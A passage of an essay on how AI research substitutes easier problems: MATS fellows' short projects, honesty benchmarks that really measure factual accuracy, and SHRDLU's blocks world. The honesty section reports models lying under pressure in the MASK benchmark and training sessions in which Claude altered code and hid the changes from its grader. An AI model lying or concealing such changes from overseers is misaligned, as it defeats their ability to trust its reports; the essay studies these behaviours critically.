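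Bartsch also found that ten weeks was too short for most fellows to get strong results. Almost all fellows wanted the extension because they felt they had only just gained momentum. About three-quarters of extension fellows then published a paper, a blog post or code. These findings come from surveys with 16 and 18 responses, plus conversations with staff. The review doesn't report which projects fellows considered and rejected.

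### Which topics fellows choose

According to the postmortem, about a third of final projects in summer 2023 evaluated or demonstrated what AI models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. In a discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS reported that 44% of the next cohort's research was on interpretability of all kinds, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control. It planned to reduce interpretability to 35% the following summer and raise oversight and control to 27%.

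Those plans depended on MATS's priorities and on which mentors were available. One mentor had supervised ten fellows that winter, far more than most. Fellows usually work out their projects with their mentors, so a mentor's interests narrow the options before any deadline does. One commenter argued that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, and so has a lot of influence over fellows' interests. MATS replied that it had approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring, and that a shortage of mentors held it back.

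The same commenter suspected that people want to join the leading AI companies because of the research done there, and also choose that research because they want to join. This is plausible, but neither side had data on why individual fellows chose their projects.

We also can't tell from the percentages whether fellows chose easy problems. An interpretability project would count toward the 44% whether it was a serious attempt to detect deception or a quick application of a familiar tool.

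### Projects as training

MATS describes itself as a program for finding and training researchers, so perhaps nobody should expect a ten-week project to solve a hard problem. A small project isn't a substitute for a harder one as long as everyone remembers that it was a training exercise. It teaches the fellow to run experiments and write up results, and it helps both fellow and mentor find out whether research suits the fellow. MATS offers extensions to fellows who show promise as independent researchers.

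There's some evidence that the training works. According to the retrospective, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated in the winter 2023–24 cohort could write a first-author paper for a top conference. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, in which 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 24 with giving them professional connections. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

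A short program may even lead people toward harder problems. Thomas Larsen, a 2022 MATS fellow, said that the program gave him a much deeper view of alignment and that afterwards he felt able to focus on its most important parts. One of his mentors was John Wentworth, who has argued that most alignment researchers avoid the hard problem. However, Larsen's comment is a testimonial on MATS's website, where disappointed fellows are unlikely to be quoted.

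Choosing a project to fit a short fellowship risks becoming a habit. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, new labs copy the methods of the labs that trained them. A fellow might similarly learn that a good research question is one that fits into ten weeks. She may then choose questions of that size even when she has three years, and sincerely believe they are the most important ones.

No study appears to have tested whether shorter programs lead people in AI safety to choose easier problems. MATS shortened its program from 12 weeks to 10 in 2026, but the effect of that change can't be isolated because the autumn program also added tracks on biosecurity and on founding organizations. A better test would be to guarantee a full year to some fellows, chosen at random, before they pick a project. Reviewers who didn't know who had the guarantee could then rate how directly each project addressed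 its threat model. Since most fellows get an extension anyway, the guarantee wouldn't cost much.

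## Audits of AI honesty tests that measure factual accuracy

A newcomer to AI safety who worries about AI systems deceiving people will probably look for an existing honesty test to use in her project. Several tests called honesty tests consist of factual questions, so a model does well by knowing the answers. A model that lied whenever it benefited from lying could do equally well, because it has no reason to lie on a quiz about capital cities.

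### Truth, belief and deception

A speaker is truthful if their statements match the world, and honest if their statements match what they believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define both as rules about every statement S that an AI system makes:

Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true  
Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S

Suppose the last train leaves at 11:00, and a traveler asks a clerk about it.

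| The clerk's answer | The clerk believes it | The clerk disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| "11:00" (true) | Truthful and honest | Dishonest, but true by accident |
| "Midnight" (false) | An honest mistake | A lie, if the clerk wants the traveler to believe it |

Non-deception means not trying to give anyone a false belief. A clerk who knows that a train is full could say, truthfully and honestly, that it leaves at 11:00, and still be trying to deceive a traveler into wasting an evening waiting for it. An actor who plays the clerk and says "midnight" on stage deceives nobody.

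A factual quiz can rank a less honest model above a more honest one. For example, one model might know 60% of the answers and lie 10% of the time when it has a reason to, while another knows 90% and lies half the time when it has a reason to. If the quiz gives them no reason to lie, the first scores 60% and the second scores 90%.

### A deliberate choice of truthfulness

Evans and colleagues understood the difference between honesty and truthfulness and recommended standards of truthfulness anyway. Checking honesty requires finding out what a system believes, and in 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 had beliefs at all. A rule that required only honesty could also backfire, because a system that gained from saying something false could comply by coming to believe what it said. And a network of AI systems might produce a falsehood that none of them disbelieved, much as a company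 can mislead the public through a spokesperson who doesn't know the facts.

They added that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. That may be right, but a system that is only partly truthful can become more truthful without becoming more honest. For example, it can go from 60% true statements to 90% by learning more facts, without lying any less.

"Truthful AI" also invited confusion with its vocabulary. Someone who read only its subtitle, which refers to AI "that does not lie", would expect a paper about honesty. But the paper defines an AI lie as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit, whether or not the speaker believes it, and explains this departure from ordinary usage.

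Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They wrote that it "aims to measure the truthfulness of a model". They explained in a footnote that they didn't try to decide whether a model really "knows" an answer, because this would be hard to do systematically. They counted "I don't know" as truthful, and scored separately how informative the answers were.

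The best model was truthful on 58% of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models imitating human writing more faithfully, including its superstitions. They had dropped some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model, but other families of models showed the same pattern. So in 2021 there was good reason to think the test measured a problem that greater ability wouldn't fix.

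### From truthfulness to honesty

Within three months of TruthfulQA's release as a test of truthfulness, researchers were using it to test honesty. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an aligned AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that an honest AI should, "at its most basic level", give accurate information, and should also express the right amount of uncertainty and be honest about its own abilities. They then ran TruthfulQA "to further evaluate our models' honesty".

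These researchers, who worked at Anthropic, acknowledged that they had used an easier problem, so they didn't sincerely substitute it for the one they meant to solve. They found it "a bit ironic" that their models did best on their own honesty questions, since the models certainly made things up in conversation. In a footnote, they wrote that whether an answer is honest depends on what the AI knows, and called it "a major weakness" that their tests ignored this.

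Anthropic's later reports are harder to judge. The *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* has a section called "Honesty evaluations", which tests whether the model makes things up, recalls facts and answers accurately from long documents. For factual recall, Anthropic used 150 questions and counted wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty, so a model could do better by bluffing less. But none of these tests compared the model's statements with its beliefs.

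Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a core aspect of honesty as not asserting things the model "knows to be false". It then says Anthropic measured this behavior by "comparing model answers to ground truth answers", which tests factual accuracy, and the section is in fact titled "Factual Accuracy". On 100 obscure questions, Claude 3 Opus got 46.5% right, almost twice the figure for Claude 2.1, and gave far fewer wrong answers. Anthropic also tracked how often the model said it didn't know. But these scores don't distinguish wrong answers the model believed from those it made up or knew to be false. The only limitation Anthropic mentions concerns wrong answers that come with a warning. This suggests that the writers may not have had the difference between honesty and accuracy in mind, though a few paragraphs in a product report are weak evidence of what anyone believed.

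*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) and *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) both still use TruthfulQA as their dataset for honesty. They describe it in almost identical words, so they may not be independent cases. Both split the dataset into training and test samples, although Lin and colleagues intended it only for models that hadn't seen any of it. Askell and colleagues had already found that showing a model some TruthfulQA examples improved its score significantly, and concluded that the misconceptions weren't a difficult alignment problem on their own. Training a model on such examples may raise its "honesty" score by teaching it what kind of answer the test rewards.

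### When guessing pays

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The model probably had no belief about the date, so its answers weren't honest by Evans and colleagues' definition. But it wasn't hiding the correct date either, so it was closer to bluffing than to lying.

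Kalai and colleagues explain part of the problem statistically. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if it has no motive to deceive.

They blame grading for what happens afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs c points instead, a guess earns

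p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure.

Accuracy is a worse proxy for honesty than it first appears, because a model that admits ignorance will score lower than an otherwise identical model that bluffs. Developers who choose models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that bluffs. If they also call the score "honesty", they could make a model less honest while believing they had made it more honest.

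Some theoretical work moves further from the original concept. *Innovation* (2026) uses Kalai and Santosh Vempala's framework, in which a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. If that source is Wikipedia, the framework counts true statements missing from Wikipedia as hallucinations but accepts false ones that appear there. *Innovation* states that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning, which is a reasonable simplification for a mathematical proof.

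### One word for several things

As CarCorp's task drifted from lead quality to "financeability" to credit scores, its name changed too, so anyone who remembered the original name had a chance to object. Researchers used the word "honesty" whether they were measuring accuracy, admissions of ignorance or resistance to pressure, so a manager who compares two honesty scores may not realize that they measure different things.

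*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects many definitions of honesty. In one, honesty is an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. The survey itself defines honesty as a model knowing the limits of its knowledge and faithfully expressing what it knows. *BeHonest* (2024) includes questions nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, to test whether models admit they don't know. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trains models to decline questions.

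If honesty includes truthfulness, TruthfulQA measures part of honesty, and calling it an honesty test isn't false. The mistake is to treat a good score as evidence about other parts of honesty, especially whether a model lies.

Nobody seems to have tested whether calling a factual accuracy test an "honesty" test leads people to mistake accuracy for honesty. An experimenter could show people the same table of scores, headed "honesty" for half the participants and "factual recall" for the rest, and ask how likely each model is to lie to a customer. If the "honesty" group trusted the high scorers more, the name would be partly responsible for the mistake.

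### The Safetywashing audit

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They first gave each language model a capability score, based on 12 tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its row of results multiplied by those weights:

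capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For models trained to chat, this number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the models are in the same order in both rankings, and −100% means the order is reversed.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
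|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its conversation suits human preferences | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It seeks less power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | It is less inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA scores also had an 83.1% correlation with the amount of computing power used in training. Lin and colleagues had reported that larger models did worse on the test, but by 2024 larger models were doing better. The models had changed while the questions stayed the same, so a reason to trust the test in 2021 no longer applied.

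Ren and colleagues note that the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Comparing TruthfulQA's 81.2% with that figure overstates its resemblance to a capability test, because the 81.2% is a correlation with the combined score, which contains less noise than any single test. It is better to compare it with the capability tests' own correlations with the combined score, which can be estimated from the 70.8% of variation that the score explains. In this kind of analysis, that share equals the average squared correlation between the tests and the combined score, so a typical capability test has a correlation of about √0.708, or 84%. By this measure, TruthfulQA looks like an ordinary capability test.

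How closely a calibration score correlates with accuracy depends on the formula. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, and Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of honesty. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, because it also gives credit for correct answers. Another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%. Two teams using different measures could therefore disagree about which model was better calibrated.

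A high correlation between honesty scores and capability doesn't prove that a test measures only capability. The companies with the most computing power might also work hardest on honesty, in which case even a perfect honesty test would correlate with capability. A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A model that repeats fewer myths is better for its users whatever the cause, but it is a mistake to credit safety research with an improvement that a bigger model would have brought anyway.

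Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as misrepresenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The word suggests bad faith, but they allow that it may be unintentional, and rankings of models can't show whether it was. The people who use a test can substitute capability for safety even when its makers were careful. In one example Ren and colleagues give, the makers of BBQ, a test of bias, included unambiguous questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that reveal bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric.

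Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of the articles in their review compared a new benchmark with others for similar phenomena. They also found that 61.2% of benchmarks defined their target as a combination of several abilities, and recommended measuring each one separately. They also suggested stating what a concept is not, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". The maker of an honesty test could state that being right is not the same as being honest. The two percentages cover benchmarks of every kind, so they can't be used to judge whether honesty tests are worse than the rest.

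### Asking what a model believes

Bean and colleagues advise that if a test requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, researchers should check that knowledge first. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do something similar for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. Several of them had also worked on the audit.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020 (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false. For this claim, it might ask for a press statement boasting that poverty has almost disappeared. The researchers record what the model states, S. They also ask the model neutrally about the claim three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, B. Another language model converts all the replies into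 a form that a program can compare.

A model is honest if its statement (S) matches its belief (B), and accurate if its belief matches the truth. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues don't count a response as a lie if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, so MASK wouldn't count the invented birthdays as lies.

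"The MASK Benchmark: Disentangling Honesty From Accuracy in AI Systems" tested 30 models and found that Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, computing power correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) but negatively with honesty (−59.9%), which is strong evidence that an accuracy test can't stand in for an honesty test.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because larger models give consistent answers more often and only a model with a consistent belief can lie on this test. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half the examples and a large one about 90% of them, and each lies in half of those cases. The test would record lying rates of 25% and 45%, although the models are equally prone to lie. It is therefore safer to conclude that larger models are not more honest than to conclude that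 they are less honest.

MASK is also a proxy for what it is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to be believed, but they build that intention into the scenarios and don't check for it in each answer. A model might write a false press statement because it is good at following instructions or playing a part. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside the scenario, about what it had said, its answers agreed with MASK's verdict 83.6% of the time. That supports the test, though a model's account of its own lying isn't ideal evidence. MASK also leaves out lies of omission, so a clerk who conceals that a train is full would pass.

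Ren and colleagues write that developers "often mistakenly interpret truthfulness benchmarks as honesty evaluations", which would be sincere substitution if true. But Ren and colleagues base this on how companies labeled their tests and on their own earlier audit. They didn't interview any developers, and a footnote by Askell and colleagues shows that people can use the wrong label while knowing its faults.

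### How far the field drifted

Many researchers never confused factual accuracy with honesty. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in a paper they titled *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They said SimpleQA also tests whether models "know what they know", and they graded declined questions separately from wrong answers. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark for hallucination, also describes SimpleQA as a factuality test. Kalai and colleagues wrote about errors and guessing without presenting either as a measure of lying.

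Research on deception also grew while the accuracy tests were spreading. By early 2025, Ren and colleagues could cite several experiments on whether models would covertly pursue goals their developers hadn't intended. Other papers soon adopted their MASK benchmark, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which tries to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activity. Some researchers kept calling TruthfulQA an honesty test, but others continued to study whether models lie.

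Tests of guessing have also improved. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy alongside a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of declining when it couldn't answer correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

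*AA-Omniscience* combines accuracy and guessing in an index that penalizes high hallucination rates. Only three leading models scored above 0 on it at launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer questions correctly than the most accurate models but had a low hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is a closer measure of honesty than accuracy is, but it rises whether a model bluffs or sincerely believes its wrong answer, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

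Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) now reports several kinds of honesty separately, with five tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that include factual questions, MASK and a review of about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior. Another test uses records of training sessions in which Claude changed code and hid the changes from the system grading its work. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarize those sessions, without mentioning the changes in its request, and the model disclosed them 96.2% of the time.

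Sonnet 5.5 answered more factual questions correctly than Sonnet 5, but it gave slightly more wrong answers and stuck to its beliefs less often under pressure. If Anthropic had still judged honesty by correct answers alone, it would have recorded only an improvement.

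## The history of small artificial worlds in early AI

TruthfulQA stated what its test left out, but some later users called it an honesty test anyway. AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were also open about what they left out when they wrote programs for microworlds in the early 1970s. Microworlds were small artificial domains that excluded almost all of the real world so that a program could handle everything in them. The best known was a table of toy blocks.

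### Why Minsky and Papert wanted fairy tales

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told their military funder in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) that AI did well on "toy" problems such as puzzles and games. But they acknowledged that when a problem required any understanding of space, time or what people want, programs hardly approached the competence of a small child.

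One of their examples was the fable in which a fox asks a crow to sing so that the crow will drop its meat. A child can say whether the fox really admired the crow's voice. Retelling the story in simpler grammar wouldn't help a program answer, because the program would still lack the idea of flattery, and the more basic idea that people say things for reasons other than that they're true.

Minsky and Papert planned to supply such knowledge one small domain at a time, and they defended the plan by pointing to physics. Their *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) describes an engineer who starts with a "fairy-tale" about a mechanical system with perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then give an absurd answer, infinite resistance at a certain frequency. The engineer recognizes this as a sign that the real system has a resonance nearby, adds friction to the model,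 and studies that range of frequencies more closely.

A weight on a spring is a simpler case of the same thing. If a force F pushes a weight of mass m back and forth at frequency ω, and the spring has stiffness k, the frictionless model gives the size of the swing as

F / |k − mω²|

which is infinite when ω = √(k/m). Adding friction, c, changes it to

F / √((k − mω²)² + c²ω²)

which is always finite but, if the friction is slight, still peaks very close to the same frequency. The false model was wrong about the size of the swing and right about where to look.

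A frictionless model of a spring works because engineers know from long experience how it fails, and can check it against a real spring. Minsky and Papert, who hoped eventually to combine many microworlds, wanted to use them "without being misled by their incompatibility with literal truth", and called this a central problem in AI. But nobody had comparable experience of how a world of blocks fails as a model of a kitchen.

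### One request to SHRDLU

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It simulated a robot arm, a box, and some blocks and pyramids on a table, and a person could type commands and questions to it in English. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long sample conversation. Early in the conversation, while the arm held a red block, the person told the program to find a taller block than the one it was holding "and put it into the box".

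SHRDLU's parser looked for groups of words with a function in the sentence, such as describing an object or an action. Here it had to treat "a block which is taller than the one you are holding" as a description of a single object. The word "one" stood for "block", and the program's records identified the block in the robot's hand. "It" could have meant either block, so SHRDLU used rules of thumb to choose the taller one.

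The program turned descriptions into searches. It stored facts as simple statements, which Winograd writes as (IS B1 BLOCK) or (COLOR-OF B1 RED). To find a block taller than B1, it could go through the objects on record until it reached one that met both conditions.

SHRDLU then had to plan. Winograd's procedure for grasping an object checked whether the hand was already holding something else. If so, the program set a goal of getting rid of that object, which meant finding an empty space on the table, moving the hand there and letting go. The arm put down the red block, picked up a taller blue one and put it in the box. SHRDLU reported which block it had taken the word "it" to mean, and added "OK".

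SHRDLU kept a record of its goals, so it could also answer questions about them. Later in the conversation, the person asked why it had moved a pyramid and then kept asking why. SHRDLU named the goal behind each action until it reached the original command, which it said it had carried out because the person asked.

### What the closed world supplied

SHRDLU had a complete record of the shape, size and location of everything on the table. When a user said that five blocks had been to the left of the box, it replied that there had been only four. A robot that saw four blocks in a real room would have to allow for a fifth hidden behind something.

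The program's use of "no" and "every" depended on the same completeness. To decide whether a block supported no pyramids, it looked for a pyramid on that block and treated a failed search as proof. It reasoned that

no record of F, and no way to deduce F ⇒ F is false

Similarly, the program counted a block as supporting every pyramid if its search found no pyramid that the block didn't support. Both rules are sound if the records are complete, but otherwise a failed search shows only that the records don't contain what the program searched for.

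SHRDLU even relied on its records of the scene to resolve ambiguous grammar. The user once asked it to "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean moving a pyramid that was already on a block into the box, or moving a pyramid onto a block that was already in the box. SHRDLU chose the second reading because the first didn't fit the scene. In a house full of objects that nobody had listed, it might not have been able to rule out either reading.

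Ownership was one of the few things Winograd left out of SHRDLU's model of its world. When the user claimed to own the blue pyramid, SHRDLU accepted the claim because it had nothing to check it against.

Other parts of the program depended less on the blocks. Its grammar covered a wide range of English sentences, and breaking a goal into smaller goals is useful for many problems besides moving blocks.

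### When a declared simplification becomes a substitute

Winograd thought it would be folly to try to give a program everything a person knows. A tiny world let him study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together. Other researchers had mostly studied them separately. He also warned that a program can succeed because its author has chosen a problem that a special-purpose trick will solve. One of his examples was STUDENT, a program that solved algebra word problems. It could work with the phrase "the number of customers Tom gets", but could not connect it with a question about how many people buy things from Tom.

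Winograd, Minsky and Papert therefore knew that the blocks world was a simplification, but their belief about how widely the work would apply was doubtful. Minsky and Papert wrote that they couldn't imagine anyone thinking their ideas were useful mainly for describing visual or mechanical structures. In their 1970 proposal, they were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way around the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements. People can be open about simplifying a problem and still sincerely underestimate how much the simplified problem differs from the one they meant to solve.

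Minsky and Papert were alert to drift in other people's work. The 1971 report describes AI as being in a "crisis of identity" because technical methods tend to become detached from their original goals. It names mechanical theorem proving as a possible case, a line of research they weren't encouraging their students to pursue.

People who saw only SHRDLU's conversation were more likely to mistake success with blocks for success with language. The blog post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that outsiders would naturally have assumed the program was far more complex than it was, while insiders, who knew how simple it was, could have concluded that understanding must be simple. This is plausible, but the post doesn't quote anyone who drew that conclusion at the time, and one commenter thought Winograd had understood the limits of the approach. Winograd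 knew the risk. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), he told an audience in Tokyo that people often read their own ideas of understanding into what a program does.

The names researchers gave their programs made this substitution easier. Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, attacked this naming habit in his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He wrote that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. He thought the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, would have caused less excitement under a name that described how it searched.

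SHRDLU would pass part of this test. Its competence at stacking blocks is real, since it would still stack them correctly if someone replaced SUPPORT with R3 throughout the program. But Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, credits it with "a simple model of its own mentality", when it had a searchable record of its goals and actions. In the 1973 chapter, he also replaced some of the program's symbols with more readable ones. He disclosed this in a footnote, but the reader still sees more meaningful names than the program contained. McDermott's essay was a polemic with hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how many people such names misled.

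### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave a name to the mistake of treating early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. He called it the first-step fallacy. Written out in full, the reasoning behind the optimism would be:

1. The method works on a small version of the problem.
2. The full problem contains more of the same difficulties and no new kinds.
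3. The method can grow to the size of the full problem at a bearable cost.
4. Therefore, more work on this method will solve the full problem.

People commit the fallacy when they conclude directly from a small success that the full problem is nearly solved. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, quotes Bar-Hillel on how this happened in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year or so and felt that a working system was close, but those problems were "just the simplest ones". Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success followed by sudden difficulty in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition.

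Bar-Hillel's point is sound, but it only removes a reason for optimism, and Dreyfus also wanted a reason for pessimism. He argued that there are distinct kinds of intelligent activity, that digital computers could handle only some of them, and that significant progress on the rest would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

About two years before SHRDLU was finished, Papert (1968) replied to Dreyfus with some venom in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He said researchers used success in a limited area as a guide to what to try next, and that Dreyfus had given no reason to call this self-delusion. The experiments Dreyfus dismissed had each taken less programming than a new computer language, so their failures proved very little. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He later lost to Richard Greenblatt's program in a game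 Papert arranged.

This is a good answer to Dreyfus's pessimism, since a small failure predicts the distant future no better than a small success does. But it doesn't support the optimists, some of whom had made exactly the leap Bar-Hillel described. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Early success does count for something, and how much depends on whether a dead end would have succeeded too. If S is success on the small problem and G is the method's eventual success on the full one, then

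odds of G after seeing S = odds of G before × P(S | G) / P(S | not G)

Suppose someone gives a method a 20% chance of ever handling ordinary English. Of the methods that would get there, 90% can manage toy blocks, but so can 80% of those that wouldn't. Success with blocks then raises the chance only to 22%. If just 10% of the dead ends could manage blocks, the same success would raise it to 69%. (All these numbers are invented.)

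A program can succeed in a world whose builder has listed every object even if its approach is a dead end. Moving the program to a new domain without rewriting it is a harder test, and MIT's programs had mixed results. Patrick Winston's program, which learned concepts such as "arch" from examples, solved some of the geometric puzzles that an earlier program had been written to solve, without much modification. But both programs dealt with simple shapes, and Minsky and Papert admitted that their programs usually needed major redesign to do something new.

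Papert compared Greenblatt's chess program to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. He thought nobody should judge that flight by its twelve seconds in the air. The comparison suits some small experiments better than others. The Wrights flew only briefly, but in real air, where controlling the aircraft was as hard as on a longer flight. SHRDLU, by contrast, moved simulated blocks with a simulated arm, so it never had to find a real one.

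### What happened to the programs

Work on wider domains had begun before SHRDLU became famous. Eugene Charniak, a graduate student at MIT, was trying to give programs the knowledge needed to follow children's stories. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) outlined a plan for a demonstration combining language, vision and action. Minsky also proposed "frames", data structures that hold what people normally expect of a situation such as a child's birthday party.

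In his Tokyo lectures, Winograd said he would now do many things in SHRDLU very differently. Most work at the time was on separate components, which people hoped to combine in future systems. He thought translating a newspaper would require building in all the varied knowledge a person brings to the task.

Meanwhile the mathematician James Lighthill had reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus quote his 1973 report at length in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, including his verdict that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Lighthill put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program has more to consider.

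A robot that can move any of 10 objects to any of 10 places has 100 possible moves and 10 billion possible sequences of five moves. With 100 objects and 100 places, it has 10,000 moves and 10²⁰ sequences, which is 10 billion times as many. SHRDLU avoided most of this searching because Winograd had written procedures for pursuing each kind of goal. But someone would have had to write such procedures for every new domain, so a larger world would have required more programming by hand instead of more computation.

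By the 1980s Winograd had "lost faith" in AI, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, and was teaching the philosophy of Martin Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. He said it was hard to formalize the common sense people use to judge which goals and strategies are relevant. His change of mind carries some weight because he had worked on the approach himself. But a commenter on the SHRDLU blog post attributes the change partly to his encounter with Dreyfus's critique, so it may not be independent support for that critique.

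### Which criticisms held up

AI systems running on digital computers now hold open-ended conversations, translate, recognize faces and prove important new theorems. Dreyfus was wrong to claim in 1965 that such things would require a different kind of machine, and wrong to suggest that programs were already near the limit of what they could do.

Chess also counts against Dreyfus. Papert had complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching far more positions than earlier programs could. Combinatorial explosion was an obstacle in chess too, but it didn't prevent success. Extending the early method worked partly because the target problem, chess, is itself a closed world in which every piece and legal move is specified.

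The systems that handle open-ended language are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Nobody wrote down their common sense as a list of statements. The Dreyfus brothers deserve some credit for allowing, in 1988, that networks might behave intelligently without a theory of the world. But they also suspected that networks would face the problem of common sense too. They suggested that a network might need humanlike emotions and a humanlike body to generalize as people do, though language models have since learned to converse without such a body.

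SHRDLU's success with blocks was weak evidence that the same methods would handle ordinary language, because listing every object and action had removed much of what makes ordinary language hard. Researchers didn't reach open-ended language by joining hand-built microworlds together, though this doesn't prove that they never could have. It also doesn't mean the work was wasted. Another commenter on the blog post traces modern work on automated planning back to the research behind SHRDLU.

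### Counting the small problems that led somewhere

Neural networks complicate the use of this history as a warning. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to sort patterns. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that such machines usually worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, which was essentially the criticism Lighthill soon made of their own side. Minsky and Papert also suspected that adding more layers would be "sterile".

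Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that Rosenblatt lost his funding and had trouble publishing. By 1970 his work looked like a clear example of the first-step fallacy. Systems that converse in ordinary language now run on networks with many layers, so the accusation of working on easy problems may have delayed a method that eventually worked. An assessment of the harm done by substitute problems should also include the harm done by wrongly accusing researchers of working on them.

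The lesson a historian draws from a case like this depends on when the account ends. The SHRDLU blog post notes that if symbolic AI had later succeeded, people would probably describe SHRDLU as an early program that understood. Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look wiser than they were, because we remember critics only when the projects they criticized stalled.

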